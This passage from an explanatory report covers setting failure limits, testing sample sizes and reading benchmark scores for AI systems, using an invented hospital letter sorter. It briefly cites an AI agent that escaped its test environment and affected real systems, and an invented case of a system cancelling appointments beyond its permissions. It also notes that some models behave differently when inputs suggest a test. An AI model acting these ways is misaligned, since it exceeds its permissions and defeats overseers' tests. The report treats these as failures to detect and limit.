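Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI by looking for failures at four levels. Component failures are faults in the model, its data or the surrounding software. In an operational-loop failure, each output may look plausible, but the system skips a check, relies on outdated memory or keeps retrying when it should stop. In a failure of agent conduct, the system does something it doesn't have permission to do, or breaches a requirement such as privacy or honesty. Network or governance failures come from how several AI systems work together or how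 people oversee them. The table gives one invented failure at each level for the hospital.

| Level | Failure | What follows | How staff would notice | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model misreads a poor scan and marks an urgent letter routine | The patient waits too long | Staff reread a sample of routine letters | The family doctor sees the grade and can challenge it |
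| Operational loop | The system times out on a long letter and moves to the next | Nobody sorts the letter | Staff compare letters received with letters sorted | An alarm sounds for any letter still unsorted after a day |
| Agent conduct | The system cancels an appointment, although its job is only to sort | The patient loses a place in the clinic | Staff review a log of its actions | The system has no permission to change bookings |
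| Network or governance | The supplier replaces the model and nobody is responsible for retesting it | The miss rate may rise | The log shows a new version number | The contract requires notice, and staff sort the letters until somebody has retested the system |

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent finds a way out of its test environment, continues past the boundary and affects real systems, while the people running the test oversee it too weakly.

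For the hospital, the column on noticing deserves the most attention, because a letter in the wrong queue looks like every other letter there. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls a failure "latent" if nothing detects or signals it when it occurs, and defines exposure time as the period between one time an item is known to be working and the next. If the hospital checks a sample of routine letters once a month, a new fault could affect about 167 urgent letters before the next check. With weekly checks, it could affect about 38.

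The analysis can include only failures that somebody thought of, and it doesn't show how often any of them will happen. At this stage, the hospital can use it to identify which failures need a limit and which can be prevented outright, for instance by withholding a permission.

### Grading the harm

The risk matrix in the NHS's *Core Information Standard* has five grades of harm, from minor to catastrophic, based partly on how many patients are affected. One death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". Assessors combine the grade with a likelihood to get a score from 1 (acceptable) to 5 (unacceptable). One death with a low likelihood scores 3, so the organisation should try to reduce the risk and may accept it only when further reduction is impractical.

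The matrix's weakness is that it describes likelihoods in words. "Low" means that the harm could occur but will not on the great majority of occasions. A 1% chance of missing an urgent letter fits that description if an occasion is one letter. If an occasion is a year with 2,000 urgent letters, we should expect about 20 misses, and the likelihood of at least one is "very high". Two assessors could therefore score the same system differently without either misreading the matrix.

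Aviation rules avoid this by tying words like "remote" to an amount of use. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a "remote" failure is not expected on every airplane of a type during its life, but may happen several times across a number of them. An "extremely remote" failure may happen a few times in the total life of all airplanes of that type. According to Sassofia (2021), an aviation training company, major failures may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones once in 10 million and catastrophic ones once in a billion, so the limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity.

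Setting a separate limit for each grade distinguishes frequent small failures from rare large ones, which a single risk score, though simpler, can fail to do. Pan and colleagues give a basic formula for such a score, in which risk is roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose one system causes 1 unit of harm once in every hundred demands, and another causes 1,000 units once in every hundred thousand. Both score 0.01 per demand. Pan and colleagues note that AI agents often have the second pattern, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones.

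### Choosing a human yardstick

People often say that an AI system should be "as good as a human" without specifying which human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. That is reasonable for measuring how close AI comes to general human ability, but it would be a poor standard for judging referral letters, because most adults have never judged one and no hospital would hire them to do it without training.

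A competent professional is a better comparison when patients would otherwise rely on one. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, says in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* that it bases its targets on the best clinical performance in published research. DERM must find 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and 90% of basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The company reports that DERM found 97% of melanomas and 98% of each of the other two cancers between December 2023 and November 2025. The best published result is a demanding target, but the dermatologists in those studies may have seen different patients, and an ordinary clinic may never match their results.

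Comparing the system with the process now in use shows what patients would gain or lose from the change. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery that people are known to perform unreliably, where even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. But a bad process sets a low standard, and different hospitals have different processes. NICE considered two studies of DERM, and each compared it with a different way of working.

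| Study | Compared with | Cancers found by DERM | Cancers found by comparison | Non-cancers cleared by DERM | Non-cancers cleared by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | Dermatologists seeing patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | Dermatologists reviewing photographs remotely | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |

DERM found slightly more cancers than dermatologists who saw patients in person and slightly fewer than those who worked remotely, though chance could explain both differences. It was much worse than the in-person dermatologists at recognizing harmless lesions. A hospital with a good remote service therefore faces a different decision from one that sees every patient in person.

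Neither study tested whether DERM was equivalent to the dermatologists. The NICE committee found no evidence that DERM missed more cancers than they did, but the 95% confidence interval for its 94.0% sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study could not rule out that DERM missed 15% of cancers. Anyone who claims that a system is as good as a professional should state in advance how much worse it could be and still count as equivalent, then run a test large enough to rule out a bigger difference.

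An absolute limit on failures can be set without measuring how often people fail. It suits tasks that people have never done, and harms that nobody would excuse just because staff cause them too. But a limit chosen without looking at current practice can exclude a system that would have been an improvement.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends that, for a fair comparison between people and an AI system, both get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's warning that a difference in how people and machines take a test can look like a difference in ability. If the hospital's staff normally sort letters with the patient's record open, a test on the letters alone will make them look worse than they are. They may look better than they are if they take the test in a quiet room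 and know that someone is counting their mistakes.

Both sides also need a reliable answer key. In DERM-003, a single dermatologist supplied the accepted diagnosis for lesions that nobody had biopsied, and the NICE committee worried that this could bias the results. The hospital could ask two consultants to grade each letter independently, without seeing the AI's answer or the staff's, and a third to settle disagreements.

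*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish the uncertainty of the human result and any important differences between the human test and the AI's. Suppose the staff's 2% in the invented example comes from an audit in which they missed 8 of 400 urgent letters. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.9% to 3.9%, so a new system that misses 2% might miss about half as many urgent letters as the staff or about twice as many.

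### Allowing for copies and autonomy

A failure rate that seems negligible for one machine can be substantial for a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours to 1,000 aircraft over 30 years and find that the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.1. Their figure implies that each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, or about 100 million hours in total for the fleet. At the limit, the expected number of failures in that time is 0.1, and when the expected number is this small, the chance of at least one failure is nearly the same.

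Each aircraft also has many critical systems. If ten of them each just meet the limit and fail independently, the expected number of failures rises to 1 and the chance of at least one failure rises to about 63%. This is why Littlewood and Strigini think one in a billion is a reasonable requirement.

The same arithmetic applies to software that a supplier sells to many customers. Suppose 100 hospitals use a system that misses 1% of urgent letters, which is about 20 letters a year at each hospital and 2,000 in total. A hospital's board may accept 20, but a national regulator has to decide whether 2,000 is acceptable, and may want a stricter rate for a widely used product than any one buyer would ask for.

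Autonomy matters because a reviewer can catch some of the system's mistakes. According to NICE, if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, adding a professional's review could raise this to about 98%. The reviewer would then catch about three of the five cancers that DERM misses in every 100. If the hospital's reviewers caught the same share of the urgent letters their system missed, a system that missed 2.5% would leave about 1% missed after review. Without a reviewer, the system itself would have to miss no more than 1%.

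However, review reduces the time the system saves. At two NHS trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions that a lesion was suitable for discharge. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the system's mistakes once they get used to it being right. If the permitted failure rate depends on review, it should therefore come with a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch.

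### The hospital's claim

With invented limits, the hospital's claim might read as follows.

| Part of the claim | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Function | The system marks each letter urgent or routine, or passes it to staff |
| Operating conditions | Typed letters about adults from family doctors; one named version of the model and prompt; no access to bookings; the family doctor sees each grade the same day and can challenge it |
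| Urgent letter marked routine | At most 1% of urgent letters, shown with 95% confidence |
| Death resulting from such a miss | At most 1 in 100,000 urgent letters |
| Routine letter marked urgent | At most 5% of routine letters |
| Letter passed to staff | At most 15% of all letters |

The 1% limit is half the staff's miss rate and close to the bottom of the range from their audit. A system that meets it is therefore unlikely to be worse than the staff, even if their true miss rate is lower than the audit's estimate. The hospital would have the same reason to set this limit for any replacement, including one with a long track record. The 5% limit on false alarms allows 1,900 routine letters a year into the urgent queue, nearly doubling it.

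"95% confidence" is used here in the classical sense that a system with a true miss rate above 1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that the hospital is 95% sure the system meets the limit.

One hospital could not check the limit on deaths directly in a trial, because it would take 50 years to receive 100,000 urgent letters. It has to calculate the figure from rates it can examine. Suppose the system misses 1% of urgent letters, 1% of the missed patients would die if nobody corrected the mistake, and family doctors catch 90% of those mistakes when they see the grade. Multiplying 1% by 1% by the 10% of mistakes that doctors don't catch gives one death per 100,000 urgent letters.

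This calculation assumes that family doctors are as likely to catch fatal mistakes as any others. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence that they fail independently. The same caution applies here, because a rushed doctor may write a vague letter that the system misreads, and then be too busy to look at the grade. If doctors catch only half of the fatal mistakes, the rate is five times the limit. The hospital should test the family doctors' check on letters that the system got wrong. Until then, it should describe 1 in 100,000 as a target that it has not yet shown the system to meet.

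## How much testing a claim needs

The hypothetical hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that its new system marks at most 1% of urgent letters as routine. The number of letters it must test depends on how many misses it allows during the test and, with some methods, on what it already knew about the system.

### Testing without a single miss

A system that misses exactly 1% of urgent letters is just at the limit. It sorts each urgent letter correctly with probability 0.99. If its results on different letters are independent, it gets two in a row right with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and *n* in a row with probability 0.99^*n*. The hospital wants this probability to be 5% or less, so that a system this bad would rarely pass the test. The probability first falls below 5% at 299 letters. A worse system would be even less likely to pass.

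In general, *n* demands without a failure support a failure rate below *p* with confidence *c* when

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *c*

Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*). For 95% confidence and a small *p*, this is about 3/*p*, which is a quick way to check a sales claim. A supplier who claims a miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence should be able to show test results for about 3,000 urgent letters with no misses.

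At the invented hospital, 299 urgent letters arrive in about eight weeks. Only 5% of letters are urgent, so somebody has to go through nearly 6,000 letters to find them. The hospital could test 138 urgent letters if it accepted 75% confidence, or 69 if it accepted 50%. Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for vehicle components. A supplier that says its product was "tested to a 1% miss rate" without giving the confidence level may have tested very little.

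Testing the limit of one death per 100,000 urgent letters would take 299,572 urgent letters without such a death, or about 150 years of referrals. A hundred similar hospitals could collect that many in 18 months, but they would all have to use the same version of the system and trace what happened to every patient.

### Allowing for misses

A test that permits no misses also rejects many good systems. A system that misses 0.5% of urgent letters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting 299 in a row right. The hospital can permit one miss if it tests more urgent letters. If a system misses 1% of them, the chance that it misses at most one of *n* is 0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1), which falls below 5% at 473 letters. Permitting two misses requires 628 letters.

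| Urgent letters tested | Misses permitted | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A system at the limit is equally likely to pass any of the three tests, but a good system is more likely to pass the longer ones. If the hospital expects the system to miss about 0.1% of urgent letters, the 473-letter test may be worth the extra month. If it expects 0.5%, none of these tests is much use. A test that gave such a system an 80% chance of passing would need roughly 1,900 urgent letters, nearly a year's supply.

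### Extending a test after a miss

Suppose the hospital plans to test 299 letters and the system misses one. The supplier asks the hospital to continue to 473 letters, since a test of that length permits one miss. After another miss, the supplier asks for 628. Each number is correct if the hospital chooses it before the test starts, but extending the test after each miss gives a bad system three chances to pass.

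A system with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing at 299 letters. It has a further 2.60% chance of passing at 473, by missing one of the first 299 and none of the next 174, and a 1.79% chance of failing at both points but passing at 628 with only two misses. Altogether it passes about 9.3% of the time, nearly twice the 5% that the hospital meant to allow. If the hospital agreed to every request for an extension, the system would be certain to pass eventually, because a lucky run would bring its record within the limit.

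The hospital can avoid this by choosing the number of letters and permitted misses before the test begins. It can also plan for an extension, as long as it makes the test stricter to compensate. For example, it could pass the system if it misses none of the first 368 letters, or if it misses one of them but none of the next 129. A system that misses 1% of letters would pass this test just under 5% of the time. Allowing the extension makes the shortest possible test 69 letters longer.

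Buyers face the same problem when they test several products and choose whichever passes. If the hospital ran the 299-letter test on five systems that each missed 1%, the chance that at least one passed would be about 22%.

### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually try to fix the failures they find, so it might seem that enough testing and fixing could achieve a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose engineers did this, and use a statistical model to estimate the mean time to the next failure after each repair.

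| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, while the remaining faults take longer to find and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

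Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same pattern in six experimental programs. One failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, on 0.26% after three, and on 0.077% after six. They extended the trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, for software that handles ten inputs a second. To reach it, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These are rough estimates, since they assume that a trend from a handful of bugs continues for many more, but even if the 340,000-year figure were a thousand times too high, testing would still take centuries.

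These calculations also assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. So if the supplier changes the letter sorter after a miss, the hospital should restart its count from zero, with letters the supplier did not use to make the repair.

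Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that seldom act but that engineers can test quickly. Software that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target. If it received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. A letter sorter has some of this advantage because it can work through a year's archived letters much faster than they arrived. But somebody has to work out the right answer for each letter, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program.

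### *Driving to Safety*

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in 2016. Many Americans die on the road because Americans drive so much, but deaths per mile are rare, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
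|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test cars have no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Smaller improvements take more driving to detect. If the cars were 5% safer than human drivers instead of 20%, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

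Ten years later, Waymo reports having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost as many as the smallest of the figures for deaths, 275 million. But the calculation requires all 275 million miles to be free of deaths and driven by a car that doesn't change. Waymo also accumulated its miles by carrying passengers, so they can't show that anyone could have proved the cars' safety before release.

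More frequent events are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had roughly 64 crashes, while human drivers would have had about 203. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it still depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their cars' low-risk driving with a human average that includes high-risk conditions.

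### Counting what the hospital already knows

Kalra and Paddock's method leaves out everything an engineer knows about a car before its first mile. In a 2025 post to the safety engineers' mailing list, Strigini agreed that establishing a car's safety through test driving alone would take too long. But Strigini thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence in the car, because nobody would develop one without taking many precautions first.

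Bayesian statistics is designed for this question. The assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Unlike in the classical calculations above, "95% confidence" here means the assessor is 95% sure the system meets the limit.

A standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can justify so much detail, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient set of probabilities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is dangerous when failures are rare, because the test results may be too few to outweigh a mistaken assumption. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement.

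Suppose the supplier designed the letter sorter to miss no more than 0.1% of urgent letters. The hospital examines how the supplier built and checked the sorter, and decides there is a 50% chance that it meets this goal. Call the goal *e*, the hospital's prior confidence *q* and the limit it wants to establish *p*, which is still 1%. The hospital makes no claim about how far below 0.1% the miss rate is if the sorter meets the goal, or how far above if it doesn't.

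A clean test would be least reassuring if every system that met the goal missed exactly 0.1%, because a better one would be more likely to produce a clean result. Similarly, the most deceptive bad system is one just over the 1% limit, since a much worse one would probably give itself away. The method therefore puts all the favourable belief at *e* and all the rest just above *p*. After *n* urgent letters without a miss, the hospital's confidence that the miss rate is no more than *p* is at least

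*q*(1 − *e*)^*n* / [*q*(1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The calculation is easier to follow as odds. A prior confidence of 50% that the system is good means odds of 1 to 1. A good system gets a letter right with probability 0.999 and a bad one with probability 0.99, so each correct letter multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, an increase of about 0.9%. The hospital reaches 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, after 326 correct letters in a row.

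| Prior confidence that the system meets the 0.1% goal | Starting odds | The odds must grow by a factor of | Urgent letters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4.75 | 173 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 | 326 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 | 569 |

Every row has the same permitted miss rate and final confidence. To support the same claim, a system with weak earlier evidence needs over three times as much testing as one with strong earlier evidence.

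The 299 letters of the classical rule correspond to a prior confidence of about 56%. In Zhao and colleagues' results for self-driving cars, the amount of testing needed also depends on prior confidence. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that its death rate is no higher than theirs. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's classical figure of 275 million lies between the two.

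The method can save a lot of testing, but only if the evaluator can justify a high prior confidence. Ninety per cent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, before it has driven on a public road, is a remarkable claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional methods. They would also consider how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, proved free of safety faults after long use.

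Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a supplier's past successes can give in its next product. If all *n* earlier products from the same process met their goals, and the assessor had no opinion of the process beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet its goal is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three successes out of three give 80%, and eight out of eight give 90%. These figures are probably too high, since they depend on the new product resembling the old ones and on somebody having established that the old ones succeeded. In the invented example, showing with 95% confidence that just one earlier product met the 0.1% goal would take 2,995 urgent letters without a miss.

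The number of letters needed also depends on the design goal. If the goal were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, a hospital with 50% prior confidence would need 585 letters instead of 326, because a system at the goal would be harder to tell from one just over the limit. No amount of clean testing can support a limit below the goal, because the hospital made no claim about rates lower than that.

The supplier will want the hospital to use a high prior confidence. The hospital should have someone with no stake in the sale choose the figure before seeing the test results, and should repeat the calculation with a lower figure. If people in the hospital can reasonably defend any figure from 50% to 80%, it should test 326 letters.

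### What the record leaves out after a failure

Whether the hospital's log records the type of failure makes no difference until the system fails. After a failure, it can make a large difference, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). The paper studies software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene. Such software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and so can a letter sorter.

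To apply their method, suppose the hospital sets a single limit of 1% on wrong decisions of both types together and is 80% confident that the system meets a goal of 0.1%. It then needs 173 letters without a wrong decision. If the system gets one wrong, a sceptic could argue that a system that met the goal would almost never make a mistake, so this one is probably bad. The hospital can limit the force of this argument if it can show that even the best system of this kind gets at least 1 letter in 10,000 wrong. It then needs 621 letters in total, including the wrong one.

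If the logged mistake was a missed urgent letter, the sceptic has a stronger argument: a good system's few mistakes would nearly all be false alarms. If the hospital can show that every such system makes each type of mistake at least once in 20,000 letters, it needs 759 letters. If it has evidence only for the combined minimum of 1 in 10,000, no number of correct letters will restore its confidence, because the sceptic can argue that a good system would never miss an urgent letter, as this one did.

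Salako and Muhammad found a much larger gap at the extremely low failure rates they considered. In one case, the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has evidence of a minimum rate for each type, needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with a less detailed record needs. The assessor with less information therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The method is designed to be cautious, but its guarantee covers only the evidence that goes into it.

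Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who can't recover the missing details calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. This is safe, but it may leave the assessor with no confidence at all. Few people would hold beliefs as extreme as the sceptic's. Anyone who divided failures into enough types could also make every failure the first of its type, and no system would ever recover from one. The hospital should record whether each mistake was a missed urgent letter or a false alarm, and set a separate limit for each, as its actual claim does. To answer the sceptic, it should also collect evidence of how often similar systems make each type of mistake.

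### When the assumptions fail

All these numbers hold only if the test letters are independent and representative, the hospital knows the right answers, and the system doesn't change. Each of these conditions can fail in ways that a longer test won't fix.

Letters from the same family doctor often share a template and a writing style, so a system that handles one correctly may well handle them all. In an extreme case, suppose the 299 urgent letters come from 60 practices, and the system gets either all or none of each practice's letters right. The hospital then has only 60 independent results, which support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5%, not 1%. Salako and Muhammad found that even some doubt about independence can limit how much confidence a long run without failures justifies. In their worst-case calculations, confidence rises at first but eventually falls,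 because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

The hospital has to take its test sample from all of last year's letters and check again which are urgent. Using 299 letters that staff marked urgent would be easier, but it would leave out the urgent letters that staff missed, which may be the hardest ones. A system that missed exactly the same letters as the staff would get a perfect score on that test, even though its miss rate would be 2%, twice the limit. Results from elsewhere need the same caution. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence about country lanes.

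Errors in the answer key can also badly distort the result, because routine letters far outnumber urgent ones. Suppose the consultants who grade the test letters recognise every urgent one but wrongly mark 1% of routine ones as urgent. In a year's letters, they would label 2,380 as urgent, including 380 that were really routine. A perfect system would appear to miss 16% of urgent letters. A third consultant could correct most of these errors by reviewing every apparent miss, but wouldn't find mistakes that the system and the graders had both made. Some letters may also have no clear right answer. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) treats this kind of ambiguity as an error rate that no amount of training can remove. If competent consultants disagree about 3% of urgent letters, the hospital can't establish a 1% miss rate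 until it has decided how to count those letters.

The assumption that the system stays the same is the least realistic, since Koopman suggests that self-driving cars may get new software every week and that each update could invalidate the earlier miles. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to this case. Suppose the hospital started with 80% prior confidence, tested 173 letters without a miss, and then received a new version. By their formula, if the hospital is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs only 29 more clean letters to support the same claim. If it is only 80% sure, it needs 241, more than the 173 for the old version. It needs more because it had good evidence that the old version met its design goal, but has only a weaker belief about how the new version compares. If the supplier provides equally good evidence about how it built and checked the new version,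 the hospital can start again with 173.

Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume a system stays the same, but defends calculations that do so because they give a best case. If a supplier has too little evidence to support its claim even when every past result counts in full, that evidence certainly can't support the claim for a system that has changed since.

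## Choosing benchmarks and reading their scores

The supplier will probably offer the hospital a benchmark score before the hospital tests the system on any letters. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Suppose the supplier's system answered 90% of 200 medical exam questions correctly. That is almost no evidence that it marks at most 1% of urgent letters as routine. The exam score may help the hospital rule out a weak product, but to support the 1% claim, the hospital needs a test much closer to the task of sorting letters.

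### Whether a benchmark bears on the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging what AI evaluations establish, has evaluators first decide whether their claim concerns a criterion or a construct. A criterion is an observable outcome, such as the share of urgent letters in the wrong queue. A construct is an abstract ability, such as medical reasoning, which people can only infer from how a system does on tasks. The hospital's claim concerns a criterion, while the exam is supposed to measure a construct. To use exam scores as support for the claim, the supplier would need evidence that systems with higher scores miss fewer urgent letters. That relationship may not hold, because an exam question usually sets out the relevant facts and asks for a diagnosis, whereas a referral letter may mention the worrying symptom only once, after a page of old test results.

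The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, published the guide *Best Practice* in July 2026 for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It advises them to write down what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, check whether that claim is accurate, and read the test items where possible. Reading the items takes little time and often shows whether the benchmark fits the intended use. For example, a consultant who needs a system to work with letters can look at 20 exam questions and see that none of them resembles a letter.

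Even a benchmark made of real letters may have the wrong mix of urgent and routine ones. Suppose a system misses 1% of urgent letters and wrongly marks 5% of routine ones as urgent. If half the benchmark's letters are urgent, about 95% of the letters it marks urgent will be. At the hospital, where only 5% of letters are urgent, that figure would fall to about 51%, because there are so many more routine letters to mark wrongly. The hospital should therefore ask for the two error rates separately. Another drawback of artificial tests is that some models behave differently when the input suggests a test.

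The benchmark must also be new to the system. A model trained on the questions may remember the answers, a problem known as contamination, and even practice with the benchmark's format can raise its score. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk. For a public benchmark, the hospital can ask whether it was published before the model's training ended, and whether anyone has tested the model on newly written questions of the same kind. A much lower score on equally difficult new questions would suggest memorisation. A model can also search for the answers online during the test, so the International Network recommends turning off internet access unless the task needs it.

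### Building a local test set

No public benchmark is likely to match one hospital's referral letters, so the hospital may need to build its own test. The International Network's guide doesn't cover how to build one, but its advice on running a test still applies. The hospital could proceed as follows.

1. Write grading rules from the definitions in the claim, including a rule for letters on which competent consultants disagree.
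2. Draw letters at random from a recent period, across every department and including those that staff marked routine.
3. Remove whatever identifies the patients, and make sure the contract forbids the supplier to keep the letters or train on them.
4. Have consultants grade the letters, using the same method as for comparing the system with staff.
5. Divide the letters into a few for trying things out, a tuning set for adjusting the prompt and settings, and a final set that nobody uses until the adjustments are over. Letters about one patient, and preferably from one practice, belong in the same set.
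6. Run a handful of letters, read the system's output, and check that the log records the model version and settings.
7. Run the final set once, then have a person read every apparent miss and a sample of the other results.

The division in step 5 matters because a prompt adjusted until it does well on certain letters will partly fit the quirks of those letters. The International Network calls reporting results on the tuning data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but adds that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage. The hospital's final set, for example, needs 299 urgent letters to support the 1% limit. If those were only 20–30% of the total, the hospital would need six to nine months' worth of urgent letters. It would do better to reserve the 299 first and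 tune on a smaller set.

The manual reading in step 7 can catch faults in the test as well as in the system. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steered home buyers towards particular areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual audits were essential for finding invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The test also used another AI model as the judge, and would have stopped working if that model's supplier had withdrawn it. The hospital doesn't need an AI judge to compare "urgent" with "routine". If it uses one to grade the system's written reasons, it should first compare the judge's grades with human grades on a sample of them.

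### The uncertainty in a score

A score of 90% on 200 questions is an estimate, and another 200 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different one. If the questions are independent, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 86% to 94%. (The formula fails close to 100%. For a perfect score it gives an interval of zero width, so the hospital needs the exact calculation from the previous section to test its 1% limit.)

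Related questions widen the interval. Suppose the 200 questions cover 40 patients, with five questions about each. A system that misunderstands a patient's history may get all five wrong. If results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval runs from about 83% to 97%. The supplier would learn more by adding new patients than by adding questions about the same 40.

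Comparing two systems requires their answers to each question as well as their totals. Suppose a second system scores 86% on the same 200 questions. The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the difference is real. If the systems disagree on only 12 questions and the first is right on 10 of them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they have the same totals but disagree on 48 questions, with the first right on 28, chance would do so about 30% of the time.

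Such intervals are often hard to interpret because two kinds of accuracy get confused. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. If a system gives the same answers every time and gets 180 of the 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, but its generalised accuracy is uncertain because the 200 questions are only a sample. The interval from 86% to 94% is for generalised accuracy, which is usually what a buyer cares about.

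Which system appears to be better can depend on whether accuracy is measured on the benchmark's own questions or estimated for similar questions in general. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A supplier could truthfully report that its model beat a rival on a test, even though the results didn't establish that it would win on a new set of similar questions.

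Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. A simple version gives each AI model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and calculates the chance of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

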